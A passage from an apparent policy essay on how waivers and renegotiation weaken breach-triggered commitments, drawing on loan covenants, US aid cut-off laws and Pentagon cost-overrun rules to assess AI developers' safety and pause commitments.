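This holds while *w* is below 62.5%. If the Developer waives 60% of suspensions, the Customer's average loss from suspension after a breach is 32, so the breach isn't worth it. At 65%, the average loss falls to 28 and the breach becomes worthwhile. The Developer could therefore waive more than half of all suspensions and still deter this Customer.

The general condition for deterrence is *d*(1 − *w*)*S* > *G*, where *d* is the chance of detection, *w* the waiver rate, *S* the loss from suspension and *G* the gain from the breach. The table shows how the highest waiver rate at which the threat still deters changes with *d*, *S* and *G*.

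| Gain from the breach | Cost of suspension | Chance of detection | Clause deters if the waiver rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 30 | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 60 | 100 | 80% | 25% |
| 30 | 200 | 80% | 81.25% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | Never deters |

If the Auditor catches only 30% of breaches, the clause doesn't deter the Customer even when the Developer never waives. Anyone trying to strengthen a clause should therefore consider the chance of detection as well as the waiver rate.

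Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, also treat credibility as a matter of degree. In their model, a central bank makes the best plan it can but breaks it with a fixed probability that the public knows. The bank is more credible when that probability is lower. Real customers rarely know the waiver rate, so deterrence depends on their guess, which a single well-publicized waiver could change considerably.

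An average waiver rate can also hide customers whom the clause does not deter. Suppose the Developer has two customers and waives 10% of one's suspensions and 90% of the other's. The average is 50%, which is below 62.5%, but a breach costs the second customer only 8 on average, so the clause does not deter it. If the second customer is a hospital that the Developer would hate to cut off, it may well know that its suspensions are likely to be waived.

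The calculation so far assumes that a waiver costs the Customer nothing. Suppose instead that the Developer charges 20 for each waiver, as a lender might charge a borrower. A Customer caught by the Auditor then loses 100 if the suspension goes ahead, or 20 if the Developer waives it, and the clause deters until the waiver rate reaches about 78%. With a fee of 40, the clause deters the Customer even if the Developer waives every suspension, because an 80% chance of paying 40 costs 32 on average. But in that case only the fee deters the Customer, and the activity never stops.

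### What renewals add

A waiver that expires gives the Developer more chances to enforce the clause. Suppose a waiver lasts a year and has a 10% chance of lapsing at each renewal. Its chance of surviving five renewals is 0.9^5, or 59%, so it has a 41% chance of lapsing within five years.

Requiring annual renewal of waivers can restore a threat that looked too weak. If the Developer permanently waives 80% of suspensions, a breach costs the Customer only 16 on average, so breaching is worthwhile. If those waivers need annual renewal, only about 47% of detected breaches (59% of 80%) escape suspension for the full five years. The average cost of a breach then rises to about 42, provided a late suspension hurts the Customer as much as a prompt one, and the clause deters again.

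A late suspension often hurts less. By then the Customer may have fixed the problem or finished the work it needed the unvetted staff for. Most people would also rather lose 100 in four years than today.

The 41% figure also assumes that every waiver has the same chance of lapsing. If half of all waivers were certain to be renewed and the other half had a 20% chance of lapsing each year, the average chance in the first year would still be 10%, but only 34% would lapse within five years. Customers whose waivers were certain to be renewed would face no risk. More frequent renewals help only if somebody reconsiders the decision. With a 10% chance of lapsing at each of eleven monthly renewals, 69% of waivers would lapse within a year, but a busy official who signs the same form every month is unlikely to refuse one time in ten.

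### The case for costly waivers

A waiver can also prevent a suspension that would do more harm than good. The Auditor may have made a mistake, or a hospital may need the Model during an emergency that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) includes "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the problems that could arise when AI systems interact, and suggests keeping humans in the loop as one response.

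It is hard to allow waivers in severe cases without also allowing them whenever they are convenient. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2002), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, describe a similar trade-off for a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. Letting the bank act on that knowledge is useful, but it also makes it easier for the bank to give in to temptation. An AI developer also faces temptations, and it usually knows more about its models than outsiders do.

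One solution is to penalize whoever uses an override. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) considers a government that has promised a fixed exchange rate. In a recession, devaluing the currency would protect jobs. But if the government devalues whenever it likes, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, which leaves the country with more inflation and no lasting gain in employment. If the government loses a fixed amount of political support each time it devalues, it will do so only when the benefit outweighs that loss, which happens only in severe shocks.

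The same condition applies to waivers. If a suspension would cost the Developer *L* and a waiver costs it *C*, the Developer waives only when *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose *L* is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 200. If waivers are free, the Developer waives almost every time. If each one costs 80, it waives in the 60% of cases where a suspension would cost it the most. That rate is just low enough to deter the Customer in the earlier example.

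These may not be the cases in which a waiver is best for the public, because the Developer would waive for its most profitable customer before it waived for a small clinic. The condition picks out the right cases only if *L* includes the harm to others, or if someone who takes that harm into account decides whether to waive.

Obstfeld also points out that the cost has to fall on the policymaker personally. If a devaluation made the whole country poorer, a policymaker who cared about the country would already count that loss, but would still be tempted to devalue too often. His example of a better penalty is a cut in the policymaker's pay, with the money going into the government budget. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a smaller bonus for the executives who sign the waiver, since shareholders would bear most of a fine on the company.

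A costly override can affect decisions even if nobody uses it. In one model of central banking, a government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can dismiss the banker, but only at a cost. When an extreme shock hits, the banker avoids dismissal by doing what the government wants. Similarly, an Auditor who knows the Developer would override a severe suspension might soften the finding, and the public record would then show no waiver.

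Political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that costly escape clauses make trade agreements more durable. A government under heavy pressure from a struggling industry might abandon an agreement that gave it no way out, but stay in one that let it raise tariffs temporarily if it accepted a penalty. Without the penalty, governments would use the clause constantly and the agreement would barely constrain them. A developer with no way to waive a pause commitment might likewise delete it from its policy, or never make it. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) finds that the cost of going back on a commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid strong ones.

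However, Obstfeld's main conclusion is that even with the right penalty, an escape clause can produce very different results depending on what people expect. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, which makes the exchange rate harder to hold and so makes a devaluation more tempting. The country can end up worse off than if it had fixed the rate with no exceptions.

Suppose the Developer has ten customers, each suspension costs it 20, and it can announce a general waiver at a cost of 80. If one customer breaks the rule, suspending it costs less than the waiver, so the Developer enforces the clause. Customers that expect this will obey. But if all ten expect a waiver and break the rule, the Auditor catches about eight of them. Suspending eight would cost the Developer 160, so it announces the general waiver for 80, as the customers expected. This second outcome would disappear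 if the Developer had to pay 80 for each customer it let off, because eight waivers would cost 640, more than the 160 for suspending them.

### The motive not to find a breach

A more severe suspension should deter more strongly, but it also strengthens the incentive not to find that the trigger has occurred, an incentive Anthropic saw in its old pause rule. Suppose a developer's executives must decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, and the evidence is unclear. They expect a missed crossing to cost the company 1,000 in lawsuits or damage to its reputation. If the required response costs 100, it makes sense to declare a crossing once they think it more than 10% likely. If the response is a long halt costing 600, they will want to be more than 60% sure. They can apply the higher standard without lying, and may sincerely believe that they are just being careful.

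They can also avoid learning the answer, by testing the model less thoroughly or by choosing tests that it will probably pass.

This weakens the case for simply making the penalty harsher. As an invented example, suppose a suspension costs the Customer 100, the Auditor detects 80% of breaches and the Developer waives 20% of suspensions. A breach then costs the Customer 64 on average. Suppose the cost of a suspension is then doubled to 200. If the Auditor becomes more reluctant to report a breach, so that detection falls to 50%, and the Developer waives 60% of suspensions because each one does more harm, the average cost of a breach drops to 40 and the harsher clause deters less. If detection had stayed at 80%, the extra waivers would have exactly cancelled out the doubling, leaving the average cost at 64.

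The motive is weaker if the person making the determination isn't harmed by the halt. An outside auditor has less to lose than the developer's chief executive, although an auditor that wants the developer's business next year still has something to lose. A short initial pause would also be an easier decision for the evaluator than an open-ended halt.

### A model of AI developers who can promise to be safe

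*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies some of these ideas to AI companies. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Each developer can follow safety precautions, which are costly and slow it down, or skip them. If a developer that skipped them wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. The simulated population has 100 developers, and each tends to copy those doing better.

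In the main example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, developers skip precautions and do better on average as a result. If it is above about 78%, they take precautions without outside pressure. In between, developers would be better off if everyone took precautions, but each is drawn towards skipping them.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a deal before the race. If both promise to be safe and one breaks the promise, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes the offender by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers promise, keep their word and punish cheats. They also skip precautions if the other side won't promise, so refusing to promise brings no advantage over them.

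The results depend on the punishment being effective. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers promise safety and then cheat. Weaker institutional punishment also leaves more unsafe behaviour in the middle range. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments work better than punishing all risk-taking, which discourages risks that they consider worth taking when the chance of disaster is low.

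That last conclusion depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, the developer that took the risk loses its gains but nobody outside the race is harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster could kill members of the public, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and it would be much harder to defend letting developers refuse the promise.

The model is also of little help in understanding waivers. Some developers in it never punish, because punishing is costly, but those that do never change their minds, and the institution always acts. The model shows what a reliable sanction could achieve, but it omits the post-breach negotiation that worried Farrell and Maskin.

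### Renegotiation in the laboratory

Cooper and Kühn tested what happens when people can have that negotiation in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014). They recruited 346 undergraduates at an American university to play a price-fixing game for money. Price-fixing is bad for customers, but between the firms it works like any other cooperation, because each must resist a quick gain and can punish the other for taking it.

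Each game had two periods. In the first, each player earned 60 points if both chose a high price. A player who undercut the other could earn 114 and leave the other with a loss of 24. In the second period, each could earn 120 if both chose the high price, but the victim could punish the cheat by choosing the low price. If the cheat also chose the low price, each earned 30, so the victim lost as many points from the punishment as the cheat did.

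Over both periods, two honest players earned 180 points each. A player who cheated earned 144 if punished and 234 if forgiven. By the earlier formula, cheating should earn more than honesty once victims forgive more than 40% of the time. If the players can talk between periods, theory predicts that they will always agree to forgive, because forgiving gains each of them 90 points. They should then expect forgiveness from the start, and cooperation should collapse.

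The students played 20 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. In the first ten they could not communicate, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then split them into groups with different rules. One group could chat before each game. Another could also chat between the two periods, when victims could discuss the cheating with their partners. The remaining groups could send only fixed messages or none.

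The result contradicted the theory. In the group that could chat only before the game, cooperation fell for several games and then recovered, with 72% choosing the high price in the last game. In the group that could also chat between periods, cooperation was higher overall and never declined.

The theory was partly right about forgiveness. When one player cheated and the other did not, 65% of victims in the renegotiation group still chose the high price in the second period, compared with 45% in the group that could chat only beforehand. In the last five games, the figures were 75% and 39%. Cheating was profitable on average in both groups, but the group that forgave more cheated less.

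Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that victims punished cheats by rebuking them instead. In the renegotiation group, 57% of conversations after cheating included a rebuke, and 48% included an apology. Cheats lost no points for being rebuked, but the rebukes seem to have been unpleasant enough to discourage cheating. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately, because every group that could negotiate between periods could also complain. If it is right, a waiver that comes with public criticism could deter more than a quiet one.

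In the group that could chat only beforehand, receiving an explicit threat of the low price also reduced a player's chance of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. But a fixed menu of messages that included threats did not work. Many players chose punishments too mild to make cheating unprofitable, and by the last game only 12% chose the high price in the first period.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to AI companies. The students earned about 20 dollars each and dealt directly with the person they had cheated. An executive who decides whether to delay a model worth billions answers to investors, may never meet the people a breach puts at risk, and can hire others to handle the criticism. The students also immediately saw the price their partner had chosen, so nobody could deny having cheated, whereas a developer can dispute whether its model has crossed a threshold.

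Estimating realistic values for the deterrence formula requires records of actual contracts, because the models and the experiment can't show how often enforcers waive real breaches or what they ask for in return. Such records are easier to find for bank loans than for AI.

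## What loan contracts show about waived breaches

A company that borrows from a bank usually makes promises beyond repaying the loan. One type, called a financial covenant, might require the company to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. If earnings fall so far that the debt exceeds that limit, the company has violated the covenant even if it has never missed a payment. The lender may then demand the whole loan back and cancel any credit the company hasn't used.

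Lenders rarely go that far. They usually waive the covenant for a fixed period or renegotiate the loan. US public companies have to disclose violations in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so economists can study thousands of them. These disclosures are probably the largest statistical record of a trigger that is routinely waived.

A covenant of this kind is a "may suspend" clause, because the loan continues if the lender does nothing. But the company stays in default until it fixes the ratio or gets a waiver, so if it can't fix the ratio, it has to ask the lender for a waiver.

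### How often borrowers violate covenants

In *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, Dichev and Skinner (2002) used a database of corporate loan agreements and found that lenders set covenants tightly, as "trip wires". Borrowers violate them fairly often, and not necessarily because they are in financial trouble.

*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) covers loans made between 1994 and 2005. Of the companies that had promised to keep a minimum net worth (what they own minus what they owe), 31% violated the covenant at some point. When the loan began, their net worth averaged only about 0.7 standard deviations above the minimum, so ordinary fluctuations could put them in breach.

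*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) found that 10% to 20% of all US non-financial public companies reported a violation in any given year from 1996 to 2008. In the paper's 2009 working version, the median violator with a credit rating was rated BB, a grade at which about 1% of companies miss a payment within a year. Violations therefore usually occur long before the lender is likely to lose money.

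### What a waiver costs the borrower

On 30 September 2005, Digital Generation Systems had more debt than its loan terms allowed. Its lenders waived the violation on 9 November but, according to Nini and colleagues, took several concessions in return. They cut the company's credit line from 15 million dollars to 4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved the amount it could invest, and tightened the limits on its dividends. They also required the company to show quarterly instead of annually that it was keeping to the investment limit. The company had very strong cash flows the following year.

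A simple example shows why a borrower would accept such terms. Suppose a company has used 60 million dollars of a 100-million-dollar credit line when its earnings drop and it violates a covenant. Cancelling the other 40 million would save the lender 1 million in expected losses at the agreed interest rate. It would cost the company 5 million, because the company would have to find the money elsewhere quickly. The lender would rather cancel than waive the violation for nothing, so its threat to cancel is credible.

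But both sides do better if the company pays a fee of 2 million for a waiver. The company loses less than the 5 million that cancellation would cost it, and the lender gains more than the 1 million it would save by cancelling. The credit line survives, and the breach still costs the company 2 million. This resembles the penance in Farrell and Maskin's game, which also lasts because the injured party gains from imposing it.

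If the company's prospects had not worsened, the lender would have had little reason to cancel and less leverage to demand a fee. Lenders do seem to excuse many such companies. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, read SEC filings to see how lenders had resolved new violations between 1997 and 2019. After just over half of the violations, the lender did not raise the interest rate, reduce the credit available, require repayment, or force the company to sell assets or raise capital. The companies in these cases had less debt than the others (32% of assets against 41%) and more cash.

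In *Creditors' Decisions to Waive Violations of Accounting-Based Debt Covenants*, Chen and Wei (1993) found a similar pattern in older loans. Lenders were more likely to grant a waiver if the company had a lower estimated chance of bankruptcy and less debt, and if the loan was small or backed by collateral. The time left on the loan made no significant difference. Griffin and colleagues report that lenders waived 45% of the sample's 128 violations, which dated from 1985 to 1988, without changing any other terms.

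In these figures, the waiver rate depends heavily on what counts as a waiver. Lenders almost always waive violations in the sense that they don't call in the loan. With a waiver rate near 100%, the simple deterrence condition in the previous section would imply that covenants deter nobody. But if a higher interest rate or less credit counts as a penalty, nearly half of violations bring a substantial one. A company in serious trouble is also likely to be treated worse than average, because free waivers go mostly to healthier borrowers.

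Breaches are also hard to measure. One study compared the thresholds in a loan database with companies' published accounts and estimated that lenders enforce only 11% of breaches. Griffin and colleagues cite a warning that errors in such data may inflate the number of breaches counted, which would make lenders look more lenient than they are.

### Comparing companies just either side of the line

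In one of Chava and Roberts' two samples, average investment fell from 8.6% of a company's capital per quarter before a covenant violation to 5.1% afterwards. That drop alone doesn't show that the violations caused it, because companies that violate covenants tend to be doing badly, and such companies invest less whatever their lenders do.

Chava and Roberts therefore compared companies close to the threshold, a method known as regression discontinuity. If a loan requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion is probably in much the same condition as one with $1.05 billion. But only the first company's lender has gained the right to demand repayment. If investment drops sharply at the threshold, that right is the most likely reason.

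They looked at quarters in which the company was within 20% of its threshold, and adjusted for differences such as cash flow and investment opportunities. Violations reduced investment by 0.7 to 1 percentage points of capital per quarter. The main estimate, about 1 point, is a 13% fall compared with investment when companies were not in violation. Most of the raw drop therefore probably came from the companies' own problems, but a real effect remains. The estimate covers all violations, including those the lender waived, so it shows that violations reduce investment even when lenders seldom call in the loan.

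The method would fail if weak companies could arrange to stay just within a covenant's limit, and some do seem to try. Dichev and Skinner found clear evidence that managers choose accounting methods that help them avoid violations. Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *A Reexamination of the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, confirmed the pattern and found that it held from 2000 to 2019, though not for the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to earnings. But Chava and Roberts's estimate barely changed when they added measures of unusual accounting adjustments to their analysis.

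Managers evidently expect some breaches to harm them, or they would have little reason to adjust their accounts in this way to avoid one. But a company that complies only through its choice of accounting method is no safer for the lender. In that case, the covenant has deterred managers from showing a breach in their accounts more than from taking risks.

The effect on investment also varied with the borrower's history with its lender. Companies that had never borrowed from their lender before cut investment by 1.7 percentage points after a violation, compared with only 0.2 for those with long-time lenders. Chava and Roberts suggest that lenders intervene more when they know less about a borrower and trust it less. The difference could also arise because long-time lenders are more lenient with familiar customers.

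### What companies do after a violation

In addition to the change in investment, Nini and colleagues found that companies made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debt and paid less to shareholders after a violation. The 2009 version reports that companies' assets grew by 10% in the year before a violation and shrank by 6% in the year after. It also reports that the chance of a company forcing out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% per quarter to more than 3% in the quarter of the violation and nearly 4% in the next. Obstfeld argued that policymakers should face a personal penalty for an override, and chief executives similarly bear some of the penalty for a breach.

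Some of this influence is informal. As part of its concessions after a violation, the doughnut company Krispy Kreme replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, 2014) found that the number of independent directors rises by about 24% after violations, and that most of the new directors have links to creditors. A lender that waives a violation may therefore gain more say over the company.

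The changes seem to help on average. In the three quarters after a violation, annualized operating cash flow rose by 5% of assets, and shares later outperformed comparable investments by about five percentage points a year. Nini and colleagues tested whether companies would have recovered anyway after a bad spell and concluded that this could not explain the rebound. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* uses census data on individual workplaces and finds that the cuts fall mainly on less productive sites and on businesses outside the company's main line. This pattern is more consistent with lenders applying useful pressure than with lenders stripping companies for cash.

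*Covenant Violations and Dynamic Loan Contracting* (Freudenberg, Imbierowicz and colleagues, 2013) found that new loans after a violation are also stricter, with interest rates 0.18 percentage points higher and more covenants, which are tighter. A company that borrows repeatedly therefore has a reason to avoid violations even if it is confident its current lender will waive them.

### When the parties change the covenant itself

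Loan contracts also change often for reasons unrelated to breaches. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements that US public companies signed between 1996 and 2005. The parties changed the amount, interest rate or end date before the loan was due in 75% of all the agreements and in more than 90% of those longer than a year. Fewer than 18% of these renegotiations were connected to a violation or a missed payment. Roberts and Sufi followed only the first renegotiation of each loan, and there are usually more. Roberts, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, finds that the parties renegotiate a typical bank loan five times, about once every nine months.

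Parties can rewrite a loan covenant without weakening it. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, separates short waivers from lasting changes to covenants. In a random sample of US companies, about 29% of loan contracts had a covenant amended at least once. The borrower had not violated anything in 43% of these amendments, and the new covenant was more often tighter than looser.

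Developers' safety frameworks have moved the other way. Most of the material changes that Zhu traced weakened, dropped or relocated a commitment. The two samples contain very different kinds of promises, but a likely reason for the contrast is that a borrower needs its lender's agreement to change a covenant, while a developer can usually rewrite its framework alone.

Luneva also warns that a document's label can mislead. If a borrower expects to violate a covenant next month and the lender suspends the covenant for that month, lawyers call this an amendment, although it has the effect of a waiver. A count of documents labelled "waiver" would miss these suspensions.

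### Loans with fewer and looser covenants

Lenders can also avoid granting waivers by setting fewer triggers. Griffin and colleagues found that the share of US public companies reporting a violation fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. The average loan contained about 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s and just over 1.5 by 2016, and even the tightest of these left the borrower about three times as much room as before.

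One study treats a loan covenant as a medical test, which can raise a false alarm or miss a real illness. It counts a violation as a false alarm if the lender waived it without a consequential change, and it counts a missed case when a company went bankrupt within a year without first violating a covenant. The share of healthy companies that violated a covenant fell from over 5% to under 0.5%, which explains 61% of the overall decline in violations. Another 25% of the decline occurred because fewer companies were in distress.

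The looser covenants also missed more distressed companies. For most of the period, more than 70% of distressed companies violated a covenant, but after the 2008 financial crisis this fell to nearly 50%. Creditors may lose money as a result. In a sample of 403 bankruptcies, they recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of their money when the company had not reported a violation in the previous year. The average recovery in the database was 54%. A plausible reason for the gap is that a violation lets creditors intervene earlier, although companies that collapse without warning may differ in other ways.

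Griffin and colleagues think the trade-off was mostly reasonable. Borrowers had become larger and lenders more scattered, which made waivers harder to negotiate, so false alarms caused more trouble than they used to. Still, waivers can fall simply because the trigger detects fewer problems.

### How far the loan evidence applies to AI

A bank that waives a violation is separate from the borrower and has its own money at risk. The trigger is a number from the borrower's accounts, which outside auditors check every year, and violations are common enough that both sides know roughly what to expect. AI arrangements share these features to different degrees.

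| Arrangement | Who can let a breach pass, and what is at stake for them | How measurable the trigger is | How often breaches are likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | The lender, which may not get its money back | A figure from the borrower's accounts | 10–20% of US public companies a year in 1996–2008, about 5% in 2012–2019 |
| Commercial access to a model | The supplier, which loses fees if it suspends a customer | Easy for an unpaid bill, harder for misuse | Probably often, across many customers |
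| A developer's own pause commitment | The developer, which bears the cost of a halt | The developer chooses and interprets the tests | Rarely, and with a new model each time |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission, which has no money at stake | The developer writes its own risk criteria | Rarely, as there are few developers |

Commercial access to a model is the closest match to a loan. A supplier such as Anthropic has many customers and can offer to keep one connected after a breach in return for closer monitoring or narrower permissions, much as a bank sets conditions for a waiver. But a bank that charges for a waiver usually asks for more when the risk is higher, because it would bear the loss. A supplier bears little of the harm from misuse, so it could charge too little for the risk and still make a profit.

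A supplier could also use a minor breach to get something it already wanted. During the 2008 crisis, lenders in poor financial health were more likely than others to cut a company's credit after it violated its loan terms, even if the company was healthy. An AI supplier short of computing power might likewise use a small breach as an excuse to drop a customer.

The finding that waived triggers still change behaviour comes from loan contracts in which the lender could refuse the waiver, so it applies least to a developer's promise to pause its own training or release. When a borrower violates a covenant, the lender gains bargaining power and uses it to get a higher interest rate or a new chief executive. When a developer crosses its own capability threshold, no outside party gains a comparable right. The developer may still decide to add safeguards, but nobody can refuse it a waiver until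 it does.

The Commission can refuse, so the EU rules are somewhat closer to a loan contract. It could presumably accept stronger safeguards in place of a withdrawal. But it has to make its case about risks that are much harder to measure than debt, and both sides have few earlier cases to guide them.

The timing of the trigger matters too. Covenants are early warnings, and the typical violator is a long way from missing a payment, so a lender can usually bargain for some weeks without much risk. Digital Generation Systems waited 40 days for its waiver and kept its loan throughout. If a developer sets its threshold at the point where a model is already dangerous, the harm could happen during 40 days of bargaining with the model still in use.

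## The record of cut-off laws in aid, sanctions and procurement

A bank that refuses a waiver is protecting its own money, but the officials who must apply an automatic cut-off law often want to keep what it would cut off, such as an ally's cooperation or a new missile. Several of these laws have been in force for decades, so researchers can count how often the cut-off took effect and see how officials avoided it.

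### Yearly waivers for Azerbaijan

In 1992, while Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh, the US Congress banned most aid to Azerbaijan's government. Under Section 907 of the FREEDOM Support Act, the ban lasts until the President determines that Azerbaijan is taking "demonstrable steps" to end its blockades and other offensive uses of force.

For almost ten years the President could not waive the Section 907 ban, though Congress exempted some kinds of aid. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States wanted Azerbaijan's help against terrorism and a supply route to American forces in Afghanistan. In 2002 Congress let the President waive the ban for a year at a time. He had to certify that the aid would serve counter-terrorism, military readiness or Azerbaijan's border security, and that it would neither hamper peace talks nor help an attack on Armenia.

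*Foreign Assistance* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that the executive branch had used the Section 907 waiver in 2002 and extended it every year since. The decision also moved down the hierarchy when the President delegated it to the Secretary of State in 2004, and a deputy could sign as well. The 2020 extension, printed in the Federal Register as *Extension of Waiver of Section 907 of the FREEDOM Support Act* (2020), was signed under a delegation within the State Department.

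Congress required the State Department to report, within 60 days of each waiver, how the aid affected the military balance and the peace talks. GAO found that the department's reports for 2014 to 2021 left out some of the required elements, including the military balance. In the same period, one Defense Department programme for training and equipping foreign forces committed about $85 million to Azerbaijan, much of it for border and maritime security, up from $11 million in the previous twelve years. GAO criticised the two departments for not documenting how they knew Azerbaijan would not use the aid against Armenia, though it did not find that Azerbaijan had done so.

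In September 2020 Azerbaijan and Armenia fought a six-week war. Joe Biden, then a candidate for President, said that Washington should "fully implement and not waive" Section 907, but CivilNet's *Biden administration again waives restrictions on aid to Azerbaijan* reports that he later waived it. The State Department responded to GAO's criticism by explaining its decision better, but the administration still issued the waiver. GAO reported that the papers for the 2022 waiver assessed the peace talks in detail.

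The renewals stopped only after Azerbaijan's assault on Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023, which drove out about 120,000 Armenians. That November, James O'Brien, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the administration did not expect to issue another waiver until the situation had really improved. In the Office of Rep. Lawler's *Letter to Rubio on 907 Waiver* (2025), dozens of members of Congress wrote that pressure from both parties had led Biden to enforce the ban in his last year in office. The Senate had unanimously passed a bill on the subject, which Marco Rubio had helped to lead as a senator.

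The gap ended on 8 August 2025, when President Trump extended the waiver while the leaders of both countries were at the White House for a peace ceremony. Rubio was by then Secretary of State. The White House's *Extension of Waiver of Section 907 of the FREEDOM Support Act* (2025) repeats the statute's alternative grounds, still joined by "or", so it doesn't show which one the President relied on. The State Department sent the Senate another extension in July 2026, according to ANCA (2026), an Armenian-American campaign group that opposes the waiver.

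The expiry date made a difference once in more than twenty years. Because each waiver lasted a year, Biden could restore the ban by doing nothing, whereas he would have had to revoke a permanent waiver. But the ban came back only after the assault, and restoring it earlier probably wouldn't have deterred Azerbaijan much. The aid that depended on the waiver came to $164 million from 2002 to 2020, or less than $9 million a year, and Azerbaijan is an oil exporter with a military budget in the billions. In the earlier deterrence formula, the loss from suspension would have been tiny even with a waiver rate of zero.

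### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

The Pressler Amendment of 1985 contained no presidential waiver. It required aid and arms sales to Pakistan to stop unless the President certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. An earlier Senate draft would also have required him to certify that Pakistan was not developing such a device, which would have been much harder to do honestly.

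Presidents Reagan and Bush signed five certificates, covering fiscal years 1986 to 1990. For most of that time Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan, and the United States sent weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Evidence of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme kept accumulating, but the word "possess" was open to interpretation, because a country that had all the parts of a bomb but had not assembled them might not possess one.

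In October 1990 Bush did not sign the certificate, and aid to Pakistan stopped. American intelligence had concluded that year that Pakistan had gone further and made the cores of nuclear weapons. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan had also made it easier to cut off aid, although Bush had signed the 1989 certificate eight months after the last Soviet troops left. The timing alone doesn't show which change led to the cutoff.

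When the certificate lapsed, the United States cut off aid and withheld F-16 fighters for which Pakistan had already paid about $658 million. It did not refund the money for years. Congress softened the rule in the mid-1990s by exempting most economic aid and releasing some military equipment, though not the F-16s. Pakistan kept its nuclear weapons programme and tested weapons in 1998. The clause had stopped American aid without achieving its purpose of stopping the programme, and by then the United States had much less aid left to withhold.

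### Cost overruns at the Pentagon

Of these laws, only the Nunn-McCurdy Act, first passed in 1982, has been triggered often enough to calculate a meaningful percentage. It applies to the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes and is based on unit cost, the programme's cost divided by the number of weapons. A "critical" breach occurs when the unit cost rises at least 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original one.

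Since 2009 the Secretary of Defense has had to terminate a programme after a critical breach unless he certifies that it should continue. He must find, among other things, that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would be adequate and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. Because he is certifying his own department's programme, he is more like an AI developer judging its own model than like a bank.

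The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counts 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015. It names three programmes from those years that the Pentagon ended after such a breach, or one for every eight breaches: a reconnaissance helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a family of ground radios. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) gives yearly counts for earlier years. Together, the two sources give about 53 critical breaches and four terminations from 1997 to 2015, a rate of about 8%. The fourth termination was of a naval missile defence programme in 2001.

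That figure could be too low, because a breach can contribute to a programme's end without being recorded as the cause. GAO lists four more programmes that breached a threshold and later ended, but could not tell whether the breaches led to the decisions to end them. If all four breaches were critical and did lead to those decisions, the share would rise to 15%, and the Pentagon would still have continued with the large majority.

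Certification did not always prevent further breaches either. Of the 47 programmes that breached any threshold from 1997 to 2009, 18 did so more than once, and one satellite programme breached four times. Breaches have since become rarer. They averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The Act may have deterred some breaches, but few analysts credit it for the improvement in costs. Tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes are equally plausible explanations.

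The Act's history also shows how people avoid a numerical trigger. The simplest method was to change the baseline. Until 2006 the Pentagon could raise a programme's cost estimate and measure later growth from the new figure, so that an earlier overrun no longer counted. Congress then added the original estimate as a second benchmark. This put eleven more programmes in breach, and 13 of the 17 breaches in the 2005 reports were measured against the original estimate. A developer that rewrites a capability threshold as its models approach it is doing something similar, except that the Pentagon had an outside body, Congress, that could stop it.

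Programmes could still avoid a breach in other ways. The manager of a Marine Corps attack helicopter programme reportedly cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". Grouping items together can also hide an overrun. The first two ships of a new class of aircraft carrier had each grown more than 20% in cost, but the law applied to the class as a whole, which had not breached.

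The trigger also produces false alarms. The Air Force once halved its order for a small guided bomb because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were spread over half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and breached the lower, "significant" threshold. Congress later relaxed part of the penalty for critical breaches caused mainly by a change in quantity.

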